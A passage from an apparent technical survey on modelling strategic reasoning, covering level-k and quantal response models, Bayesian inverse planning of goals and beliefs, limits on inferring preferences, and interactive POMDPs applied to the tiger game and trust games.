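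Level-k gives a simpler account. Against random play, Top earns an average of 180 cents and Bottom 60, so a level-1 row player picks Top. A level-1 column player is indifferent between Left and Right, so a level-2 row player expects an even mix of the two and also picks Top. A level-2 column player expects Top and picks Right. If nobody goes beyond level 2, the observed choices imply that 8% of people are at level 0, 24% at level 1 and 68% at level 2.

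### Testing the models on new games

That fit proves very little, because two free parameters can match two observations however people reason. A better test is to keep the same parameter values and predict how people play a different game. Goeree and Holt also ran matching pennies with a payoff of 44 instead of 320, which makes Top unattractive.

| | Top, with 320 | Left, with 320 | Top, with 44 | Left, with 44 |
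|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 91% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 0.05 | 82% | 22% | 36% | 64% |
| Level-k, fitted to the 320 game | 96% | 16% | 4% | 84% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% | 8% | 80% |

Level-k does very well here, but the new game is almost a mirror image of the old one, and the λ of 0.05 was only an example. A fair comparison requires fitting every model in the same way and using many games.

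Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models using the 13,863 choices in their collection. They split the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them, and scored it by the probability it assigned to the choices in the tenth. They did this for each of the ten parts, and repeated the whole process with ten different splits. Testing on new games matters because a model's rank on the training games matched its rank on the test games only 45% of the time.

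Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson published in 1994, was the best of the established models. It assumes that players reason only a few steps ahead and are less likely to make errors that would reduce their payoff more. Nash equilibrium did worse than every behavioural model on almost all of the ten datasets, even after Wright and Leyton-Brown modified it to assume that players sometimes choose at random. To fit the data, well over half of the modified model's prediction had to come from random choice.

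Quantal level-k has five parameters, and some of the estimates looked strange. Level-1 players had a λ of 0.16, but level-2 players behaved as if level-1 players had a λ of 0.05. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players were also allowing for level-0 opponents, rather than underestimating level-1 players. A cognitive hierarchy models this directly, so they combined the Poisson cognitive hierarchy with logit errors. In this quantal cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to the mixture of lower levels, and everyone above level 0 has the same λ.

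The choices in the test games were about 60 times as probable under the two-parameter model as under quantal level-k, and roughly 10^20 times as probable as under a cognitive hierarchy without errors. These ratios are so large because small advantages multiply over a great many choices. A model with seven parameters did better on average, but its results varied much more from one split of the data to another.

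Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest starting with λ = 0.20 (for payoffs in cents) and τ = 1.12. With these values, the model predicts 84% Top and 35% Left in the 320 game, which is further from what people did than its predictions with values fitted to that game alone. The researchers recommend refitting the model for each new group of people where possible.

A τ of 1.12 means that about a third of players are at level 0. Many economists assume that hardly anyone is, and a high estimate could mean that the model is wrong and counts any behavior it can't explain as random play. But Wright and Leyton-Brown also found many level-0 players with models that accounted for errors separately. They cite an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski that asked people directly about their strategies and estimated the level-0 share at between 20% and 42%.

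### What a neural network can still find

Even the best of these models might miss patterns that nobody has thought of. To check, researchers can train a neural network on the same choices, with no theory built in, and see how much better it predicts. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown did this in 2016, and their network beat the best earlier model.

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 2,416 games in which each player has two options, and recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end. The researchers scored each model by its completeness, on a scale where random guessing is 0% and the neural network is 100%.

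| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with errors, risk aversion and a separate belief about the opponent's errors | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with a network setting both error rates for each game | 96% |
| A mixture of levels, with a network setting the mixture and the error rates for each game | 97% |

Risk-averse players will give up some expected payoff for a more certain one. After risk aversion, the largest gain came from letting the error rate vary by game. People respond to their own payoffs fairly reliably in some games and much less so in others, and a model with one error rate for every game can't capture this difference. A level-2 model nearly matched the unrestricted network when a network learned to set its error rates from the payoffs, and it remained interpretable.

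Zhu and colleagues then looked for the features of games that make people err more, and combined them into a complexity index. Games were easier if they had an equilibrium that gave both players their highest payoff, and harder if they took more steps of reasoning to solve. People took longer over games with a high index, and in a second experiment they were also less sure of their choices, but the correlations were only between 0.21 and 0.24.

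The second experiment also tested whether models fitted to the first could predict how many people would choose each option in 500 new games with new players. According to the study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), level 2 with fixed error rates explained 81% of the variation between games, the mixture with flexible error rates explained 91%, and Nash equilibrium explained 26%.

These results are much weaker evidence of how many steps people take. In the preprint's comparison, the level-2 model with fixed error rates scored 86%, the matching level-3 model 86.5%, and the matching quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels, 86%. With only two options per player, different depths often lead to the same choice. An analyst can use any of the three models to predict choices, but can't conclude from a good score that people reason exactly two steps ahead.

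### How far to trust an estimated level

A player's level is counted from a starting point that the analyst chooses. Someone who guesses 22 in Nagel's game is at level 2 if level-0 players average 50, at level 1 if they average 33, and at level 3 if they average 75. The midpoint is a natural choice when guesses run from 0 to 100, but if players could name any number, positive or negative, there would be no midpoint. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) accept that a hierarchy requires a level-0 rule. They treat the rule as part of the model to test on unseen games, and find that richer rules than random choice predict significantly better. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but researchers still can't directly compare levels from studies that use different level-0 rules.

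A person's level in one game may also be a poor predictor of their level in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, had people play two families of games and found no correlation between their levels in one and their levels in the other. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other.

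Wright and Leyton-Brown point to several other studies in which people's levels were quite stable, so whether a person's level carries over may depend on how similar the games are. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest one reason for the shifts, since the same person may respond reliably in an easy game and almost at random in a hard one. The models can still predict groups, because the proportion of people who choose Top can be stable even if different people choose it each time. But a designer whose system has to deal with one particular person should keep several levels open and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person plays, rather than rely on a level measured in a different, simpler game.

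Even in a single game, a player whose guess implies a low level may be able to reason further. A mathematician who has worked out that the equilibrium is 0 may still guess 25 because she doubts that the others have worked it out. In Nagel's sessions her doubt would have been correct, and a guess of 0 would have lost. Her guess depends on both how many steps she can reason and how many she expects from the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a model by Alaoui and Penta that separates these two factors. People in the model weigh the effort of another step against what it might earn them, so both their own depth of reasoning and their beliefs about others can change with the stakes and the opponent.

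One way to tell low ability from low expectations of an opponent is to keep the game the same and change the opponent. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reports that Barak and Costa-Gomes had the same people play a guessing game against other people and against language models, and that they picked significantly lower numbers against the language models. So at least some of them could reason further than their guesses against people indicated, or were willing to work harder once they expected a stronger opponent. A guess against one kind of opponent therefore gives only a lower limit on how deeply someone can reason, and the same is true when games are used to measure how deeply language models reason.

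## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

Using a level-k or quantal response model requires knowing what each player stands to gain. Someone watching Ann cross a room often doesn't know what she wants or what she thinks she will find. In inverse planning, the observer infers both from her actions by running a model of her planning backwards.

### From actions to goals

The calculation is Bayes' rule:

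P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of goal and belief, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The last factor is the logit formula of quantal response, with β in place of λ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. Q(a) replaces the expected payoff of an action, and is what an agent with that goal and belief can expect to gain from taking action a and acting sensibly afterwards.

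Suppose Ann is in a corridor with the tea at the left end and her notebook at the right. She knows where both are, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to want either. Each step has a reward of −1. If she wants tea, a step left leaves her two steps closer to it than a step right would, so the Q value of stepping left is higher by 2. With β = 1, she steps left with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88 if she wants tea, and 0.12 if she wants the notebook.

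Ann takes two steps left. For tea, the product is 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.387, and for the notebook it is 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.007. The probability that she wants tea is 0.387 / 0.394, or about 0.98. With β = 0.5, a step towards her goal would have a probability of only 0.73, and the probability that she wants tea would be 0.88 after the same two steps. The more erratic the observer expects Ann to be, the more steps the observer must see to reach the same confidence.

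If Ann takes one step left and one step right, the two cancel and the observer is back at 50%. But a person watching her might think she had changed her mind. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested which assumptions about goals best match people's judgements of such cases. They showed 16 people animations of "aliens" walking through a simple maze with three marked goals, and paused each one to ask where the alien was heading. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, they saw an alien's past routes and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point.

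The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| No planning: the goal is whatever the last step approached | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

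The rule that uses only the last step does almost as well as the best model on current goals, because most paths lead straight to one object. The models differ when the last step is ambiguous but the earlier path is not. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to goal B. When an alien walked round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest steps fitted both goals equally well. The inverse planning models produced the same result, but the last-step rule made A and B about equally likely.

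No single set of assumptions about goals was best in all three experiments. People seem to allow for changes of mind when they explain a detour, and for regular stops when they have seen an agent take the same detour several times. A program that has to make both kinds of inference needs a prior that includes both possibilities.

### When the agent is mistaken

The maze models assume that the agent knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck in the near parking spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected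 to find it behind the building, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

A simplified version shows how Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the student is sure either that the Mexican truck is behind the building or that the Lebanese truck is. If Korean isn't his favourite, it is his second choice. He makes two decisions, whether to walk round the building and whether to turn back, and each time he does what makes sense to him with probability 0.88. All six combinations of favourite and expectation are equally likely at the start.

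| Favourite | Expects behind the building | P(walks round) | P(turns back) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.88 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.12 | 0.88 | 9% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.88 | 0.12 | 9% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1% |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.12 | 0.88 | 9% |
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.12 | 0.88 | 9% |

While the student is still walking round, the observer can't tell whether he wants and expects Mexican food or wants and expects Lebanese food, and gives each possibility a probability of 39%. A student who wanted Lebanese food would have stayed when he found it, so once the student turns back, the observer is 74% sure that he falsely expected the Mexican truck.

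The full model does this for every step of the path. It uses graded preferences and beliefs, and it updates the student's beliefs according to what he can see. Baker and colleagues compared it with three simpler models. In the first, the student always knows the truth, and in the second, walking takes no effort. The third predicts people's answers directly from the direction of movement, without modelling a mind. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios.

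In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the agent's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the agent liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, he sees what is in the north spot, checks the west, and returns to the north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. The Afghan cart must have been closed, or he would have eaten there. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to check the east.

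| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement model matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, but it did much worse on desires and cart locations. This was despite the advantage of being fitted to people's answers, with ten weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second. The full model's 0.91 for desires came nearly all from differences between seven types of scenario, such as "goes straight to the near truck". Within a type, its predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings.

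These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, which may be wrong about what the agent wants. Baker and colleagues suggest that people expect others to act more rationally than they really do. If so, a program that copied human judgements perfectly would make the same mistake.

### Agents who plan badly

In the logit formula, an agent knows the value of every action and occasionally slips. Real agents often go wrong because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a maze who wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, without realising that it needed to collect two more keys beforehand, and gets stuck. A planner who looked all the way ahead would never have done this, but the mistake is still good evidence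 that the agent wanted the blue gem.

The model gives the agent a limited search budget, which varies at random. The agent explores possible sequences of moves until the budget runs out, heads for the most promising position it has found, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that fit the move, and extends only the plans that have run out. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the observer can copy those and drop the weakest.

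In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten paths. The limited-planning model correlated with their judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard model with random slips. In one path, the agent set off as if for a yellow gem and then turned back to fetch another key. People switched their guess to the blue gem, but the standard model still rated yellow as more likely, because under that model an agent is quite likely to undo its last few steps for no reason.

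Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also knew each agent's true goal, so they could check whether the inferences were correct. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three-quarters of the way along its path, and its average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
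| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

The standard model was at chance on the gems and the server attacks because it ran out of computing time before it found a way to reach the goals. With advance information about which states the agent would visit, it was 80% accurate on the gems, 96% on the words and 100% on the attacks, better than the limited planner on all three. So the limited planner's advantage at this stage is mostly that it needs far less computation. But a quarter of the way along the path in the gems task, the limited planner was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the standard model with the extra information.

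The badly planned paths in this comparison came from the same planning model that the limited planner assumes, which made them easier to interpret. On paths by five human volunteers, the limited planner was right 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the words, so it doesn't need paths that exactly match its planning model.

### Too many goals, or the wrong ones

The standard model is slow because the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem for every candidate goal before watching the agent act. This took about five hours for the 20 server attacks, compared with six minutes for the limited planner. Hidden beliefs multiply the work, since 20 goals and 10 possible beliefs make 200 planning problems. The food-truck model could consider every combination only because its world was tiny.

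A longer list of possible goals takes more computing, but a short one may leave out the true goal. Suppose Ann is walking left to get her coat, which hangs beside the tea. An observer who lists only tea and the notebook will still be 98% sure that she wants tea, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list.

One precaution is to add "something else" as a hypothesis, under which Ann is equally likely to step either way. With a prior of 20% for "something else" and 40% each for tea and the notebook, the probability of "something else" rises to 58% if she steps left, right, left and right, a sign that the list is incomplete. The extra hypothesis doesn't help with the coat, because two steps left would still put tea at 85%.

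Another approach is to generate the list of possible goals while observing the agent. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a model that proposes goals based on the agent's actions so far, then weighs them by Bayes' rule. In a task where the agent spells a word by stacking letter blocks, the model proposes "pink" when an "i" is on top of an "n". If the agent next puts a "t" on the "p", that counts against "pink", and the model needs other proposals. The model doesn't have to plan for every word in the dictionary, but it can't infer a word it hasn't proposed.

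Language models can supply hypotheses and predictions for situations that nobody has programmed in detail. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds something with a person. The two see the target from different sides, so the robot has to infer what the person is trying to build. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, given how the construction looks from the person's side. In a second request, the model scores how well each prediction matches what the person did. These scores replace P(actions | goal) in Bayes' rule, and the robot uses the updated probabilities to decide what to do and say.

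Keeping the steps separate, rather than asking a language model directly what the person wants, lets a designer see which prediction went wrong and set the prior herself. But a language model's rating of how well an action fits a goal may not be an accurate probability, and small errors compound if the program multiplies one rating per action. Suppose ten actions are equally likely under two goals, but the language model rates each of them 0.6 under one goal and 0.4 under the other. If the goals started out equally likely, the program would assign a 98% probability to the first, even though the actions gave no evidence for it. The robot's language model avoids this multiplication by rating the whole history at once, but the robot's confidence then depends on how well the model judges the strength of the evidence from a long series of actions.

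### The same actions from opposite goals

All of these methods assume that agents more or less pursue their goals, and that they don't act differently because someone is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming that the agent is rational. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns rewards into actions. The observer sees only the actions. Here are two descriptions of Ann when she walks to the tea:

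| Description | Reward for tea | Reward for the notebook | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann likes tea | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Goes to the tea |
| Ann dislikes tea | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Goes to the tea |

Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because changing the sign of both the reward and the planner always gives the same actions. Her mistakes don't help either, since changing the sign of both Q and β leaves every probability in the logit formula unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner might ignore the reward and simply produce the observed actions.

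Preferring simpler descriptions does little to rule out the one in which Ann hates tea and always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure, the perverse description is barely longer than the ordinary one, because it needs only two minus signs. The description with a planner that ignores rewards is close to the shortest possible, since it contains little more than the behaviour itself.

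A realistic description of a person has to include their biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They therefore conjecture that the realistic description is longer than the absurd ones, and that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The result about minus signs is more secure, although it too depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

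The differences between these descriptions matter to an observer who wants to help Ann, but not to one who only wants to predict her actions, since all the descriptions predict the same ones. Suppose she eats a biscuit whenever the tin is on her desk. A helpful assistant would refill the tin if she enjoys the biscuits, but take it away if she wishes she could stop. If she asks Ben to hide the tin, most people would conclude that she wants to stop. They assume that she was thinking more clearly when she asked than when the tin was in front of her.

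Observers therefore have to assume something about how people plan. Requiring β to be positive rules out the Ann who always does the opposite of what she wants. But it handles the biscuits badly, since each one counts as further evidence that she wants them, and after a week the estimated probability that she does would be close to 1. Modelling a particular weakness, such as a limited search budget, lets the observer tell a failed attempt from a lack of interest, provided people really have that weakness. The observer can also learn how Ann plans from tasks where her goal is known and apply this to tasks where it is unknown, which works if she plans the same way in both. Another option is to ask her, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's statements about their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

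Looking at how an agent reaches its decisions can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob is playing so confidently that he may have a stronger one. She stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on her cards, which make it likely that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stays in when that chance is high or when it is low. The observer would still have to check that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that, and a human brain has no such labels.

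## Planning against an agent that is modelling you

A player's actions change what Ann sees, believes and does next, whereas an observer who only wants to know her goal can watch her without affecting her. To plan several moves ahead, the player has to predict her reactions while he is still unsure what she thinks, including what she thinks of him.

### Listening for a tiger

Planning under uncertainty is already difficult with one agent. In the standard example, Ann faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. She gets a reward of 10 for opening the door with the prize and −100 for opening the one with the tiger. She can also listen for a growl, which has a reward of −1, and she hears it from the correct side 85% of the time.

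Ann starts with a 50% belief that the tiger is behind each door. After a growl from the left, she is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door now would give her an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so she does better to accept the penalty for listening again. If the second growl also comes from the left, her belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%, and the average reward for opening the right door rises to 6.7. On her last move, she should open a door only if she is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

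This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, observations and rewards, and two sets of probabilities, one for how actions change the state and one for what she observes in each state. Her current belief summarises everything she has heard so far, so a plan only needs to assign an action to each belief rather than to each sequence of growls.

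*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) describes a two-player version of the game, in which the tiger moves behind a random door whenever either player opens one. Suppose Ben joins Ann in this version. Ann could treat him as noise, with a 10% chance of opening each door on every turn. Two growls from the left would then make her only 95% sure that the tiger is on the left, because Ben might have opened a door between them. But she would expect the same 10% even when Ben has probably heard enough to act.

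### Putting Ben's mind into the state

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, each of Ann's states combines a state of the world with a model of Ben:

IS = S × M,

where S contains the tiger's possible positions and M the possible models of Ben. A simple model might be a fixed rule, such as choosing at random. An intentional model specifies what Ben believes, what he can do and hear, and what he wants, and assumes that he acts rationally on this basis. Ann can't see Ben's beliefs or change them directly, but she can change what he observes.

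Ben's beliefs may include beliefs about Ann. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep this nesting finite by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. In general, a level-l agent can consider models of every level below l.

This level 0 is more capable than in most level-k models, because a level-0 planner chooses the best action given its view of the others. A level-1 planner already holds second-order beliefs.

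After each turn, Ann updates her probability for every combination of world and model:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(a_B | m) × T(s′ | s, a_A, a_B) × O_A(o_A | s′, a_A, a_B) × O_B(o_B | s′, a_A, a_B)

a_A and a_B are Ann's and Ben's actions, and o_A and o_B are what they hear. T gives the probability that the tiger ends up in s′, and O_A and O_B give the probabilities of o_A and o_B. The sum covers all the ways of reaching the new combination, including every observation that would change Ben's model from m to m′.

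### One round with two listeners

Suppose Ann knows that Ben also starts at 50%. They can hear each other's doors creak, though not perfectly. If Ben only listens, Ann hears silence 90% of the time and a false creak from each door 5% of the time. She listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The update takes five steps:

1. Ann predicts Ben's action by solving his planning problem. At 50%, he listens.
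2. She updates the world. Nobody opened a door, so the tiger stayed where it was.
3. She considers what Ben may have heard. If the tiger is on the left, he heard it there with probability 0.85.
4. She updates Ben's belief inside her own. He is now at 85% for the left if he heard a growl there, and at 15% otherwise.
5. She reweights each combination by how well it predicts what she heard herself. A left growl and silence have a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left, and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right.

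| Tiger | Ben heard a growl from | Ben's belief in "left" | Ann's probability before step 5 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 85% | 42.5% | 72.25% |
| Left | Right | 15% | 7.5% | 12.75% |
| Right | Left | 85% | 7.5% | 2.25% |
| Right | Right | 15% | 42.5% | 12.75% |

Ann is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, as she would be if she were alone. She also now thinks there is a 74.5% chance that Ben leans towards the left.

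Both listen again, and Ann hears the same thing. She is now 97% sure of the tiger's position, and she thinks there is a 74.5% chance that Ben's two growls agreed with each other. Suppose Ben opens a door as soon as he is more than 90% sure. If Ann listens a third time, he will probably open one and move the tiger. Before she accounts for what she hears on that turn, her 97% would fall to 0.255 × 0.97 + 0.745 × 0.5, or about 62%. If she treated Ben's actions as noise, she would expect it to fall only to about 88%, and would underestimate the downside of waiting.

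Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also work through a case in which Ann starts with no idea what Ben believes. After she hears a growl from the left and no creak, with two moves to go, she predicts that he will listen with probability 96.6%, open the right door with probability 2.5% and open the left one with probability 0.9%. The noise model still gives 80%, 10% and 10%. With three moves to play, she earns more using the better predictions than she would using the noise model. With one move, she does equally well with either model, because Ben has no time to affect her.

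### Why the cost grows so fast

Step 1 takes a lot of computation because Ann has to solve Ben's planning problem for every belief he might hold. If the programmer allows M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten problems at level 1 and a thousand at level 3.

Looking further ahead multiplies the work again. In the two-player tiger game, Ann has three actions and six possible observations, so each turn can lead to 18 new beliefs. That makes 324 beliefs after two turns and 104,976 after four, and Ann has to predict Ben's action for each one.

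The beliefs are also hard to store. Ann's belief about the tiger is a single number, but her belief about Ben's belief is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, and it can have any shape. At the next level, Ben has beliefs about which curve Ann has.

### What the shortcuts give up

In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) replace the curve with a collection of particles, each a guess about the tiger's position and Ben's belief. For each particle, their interactive particle filter predicts what Ben would do, moves the world forward, and makes a copy for each thing Ben might hear. It weights the copies by how well they fit what both players would hear, then draws a new collection of the original size. If Ben's belief is itself a collection of particles, the filter runs again inside each one.

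The filter doesn't reduce the number of possible futures, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz added a second shortcut, in which the agent plans only for a random sample of the observations it might receive. The table shows how long their programs took to plan for a level-1 agent on computers of the 2000s. In the drone problem, which has 36 physical states, a drone searches a three-by-three grid for someone who may move to avoid it.

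| Problem | Method | Moves planned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Regular grid of beliefs | 3 | 11 min 22 s |
| Tiger | Particles | 3 | 1 min 44 s |
| Tiger | Particles | 4 | 19 min 17 s |
| Tiger | Particles and sampled observations | 7 | 11 min 52 s |
| Drone | Particles | 3 | 20 min 59 s |
| Drone | Particles and sampled observations | 4 | 2 h 1 min |

Without sampled observations, the particle method ran out of memory at five moves in the tiger game and at four in the drone problem. Extra depth required even more computation. A single belief update in the tiger game with 1,000 particles took a third of a second at level 1 and nearly 12 minutes at level 2. Faster computers shorten these times, but the computation required still grows exponentially with depth.

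A plan made by sampling may be wrong, especially if it depends on something rare that no particle represents. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz derived a limit on the error at level 1, but it is very loose. For three moves of the tiger game with 1,000 particles, the limit was 78 points, while the largest loss they observed was under 3. They found no useful limit for deeper levels, where a small error in Ben's belief can change his predicted action completely.

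*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) cites work on two other shortcuts. One merges behaviourally equivalent models, meaning those that lead to the same behaviour. On the last move of the tiger game, Ben listens whether he is at 20% or 80%, so Ann can replace infinitely many models of him with three, in which he opens the left door, listens or opens the right door. With more moves to go, she can merge two models only if Ben would act the same way under both after anything he might hear. Merging loses no accuracy, but Ann has to work out what Ben would do under each model before she knows which ones match, and there may be few matches.

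The other is to train a neural network, such as IPOMDP-net, to do the planning. This moves much of the computation into training, so the network can respond quickly afterwards. But it may plan poorly against opponents unlike those it was trained on, and there is no general guarantee of how close its plans are to the best one.

Planning against many other agents calls for a different simplification. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) uses the fact that it often matters how many agents take each action, but not which ones. Ten agents with three actions each can act in 59,049 combinations, but there are only 66 possible counts. Counts are not enough if one of the ten is a leader whom the rest follow, because it then matters which action the leader takes.

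Language models can choose actions without solving every nested problem. *BeliefNest* (2025) is a simulator, built on the video game Minecraft, that keeps a separate simulated world for what each agent believes and for what it believes others believe. It turns these worlds into prompts for the language models that control the agents. Planning also requires comparing the rewards each action would lead to over later moves, and the prompts don't ensure that the language models do this well.

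### Planning in a game of trust

Monte Carlo tree search is another way to save computation. The program simulates thousands of games. For each one, it draws a possible partner from its current beliefs, treats that partner as the real one until the game ends, and records the reward from each action. It tries promising actions more often than poor ones, so it spends little time on unlikely or low-reward futures. However, it may neglect a good plan whose first few trials went badly.

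*Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) used tree search to fit an interactive POMDP to people playing a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of it as she likes. If the investor sends all 20 and the trustee returns half of the 60, both end the round with 30.

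The model describes each player by a level, a planning horizon and a degree of guilt. Guilt, written α, reduces the value of getting more than the partner:

utility = own payoff − α × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

A trustee who keeps all 60 gets a utility of 60 if α is 0, 36 if α is 0.4, and 0 if α is 1. An even split gives her 30 in every case, so with no future rounds to consider, only the trustee with an α of 1 prefers it. However, a trustee with an α of 0.4 who plans seven rounds ahead returns more than half at first, so that the investor takes her for a fair partner and sends more. She then exploits him later. If she plans only two rounds ahead, she exploits him too soon and builds much less trust.

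In the simulations, a level-1 trustee with a planning horizon of seven could exploit a level-2 investor with a horizon of two for almost the whole game. The investor could model the trustee's reasoning, but didn't plan far enough ahead to use this ability. With a fixed amount of computing power, a designer may therefore gain more from extending an agent's planning horizon than from adding another level of recursive reasoning.

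Hula and colleagues allowed planning horizons of 0, 2 and 7, investor levels of 0 and 2, and trustee levels of 0 and 1. They left out investor level 1 because a level-0 trustee can't gain from planning ahead in this game, so an investor who models her behaves like a level-0 investor. With 10,000 simulated games per decision, tree search was 200 times as fast as the earlier grid method at a horizon of two, which earlier studies had not gone beyond.

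The researchers then fitted the model to 195 real pairs. The investors were all healthy, and the trustees came from four groups. The fitted model assigned people's choices an average probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. Investors had higher fitted levels with anonymous trustees from the main healthy group than with trustees from the other three groups. Their fitted horizons were shorter when the trustee had borderline personality disorder or was a healthy person of low socioeconomic status, but not significantly shorter when they had briefly met a healthy trustee beforehand.

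These horizons describe how people played and may understate how far ahead they could plan. Hula and colleagues tested their method on simulated players and found that when the trustee was impulsive, it often estimated a horizon of two for investors whose true horizon was seven. Long-term planning doesn't help against such a trustee, so both kinds of investor make much the same choices. In the model, all players think their partner is one level below them and has the same horizon as they do. They learn about the partner's guilt during the game, but never about its level or horizon.

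Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, used the same kind of model to compare groups of investors. They recruited 78 adults, aged 39 to 45, from a trial that had randomly assigned children from poor families to five years of intensive early education or to a control group. According to the model, those who had received the early education planned further ahead. Random assignment makes this comparison stronger than one between self-selected groups, although 33 of the original 111 children were not in the follow-up.

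### Where to stop, and what to put at the bottom

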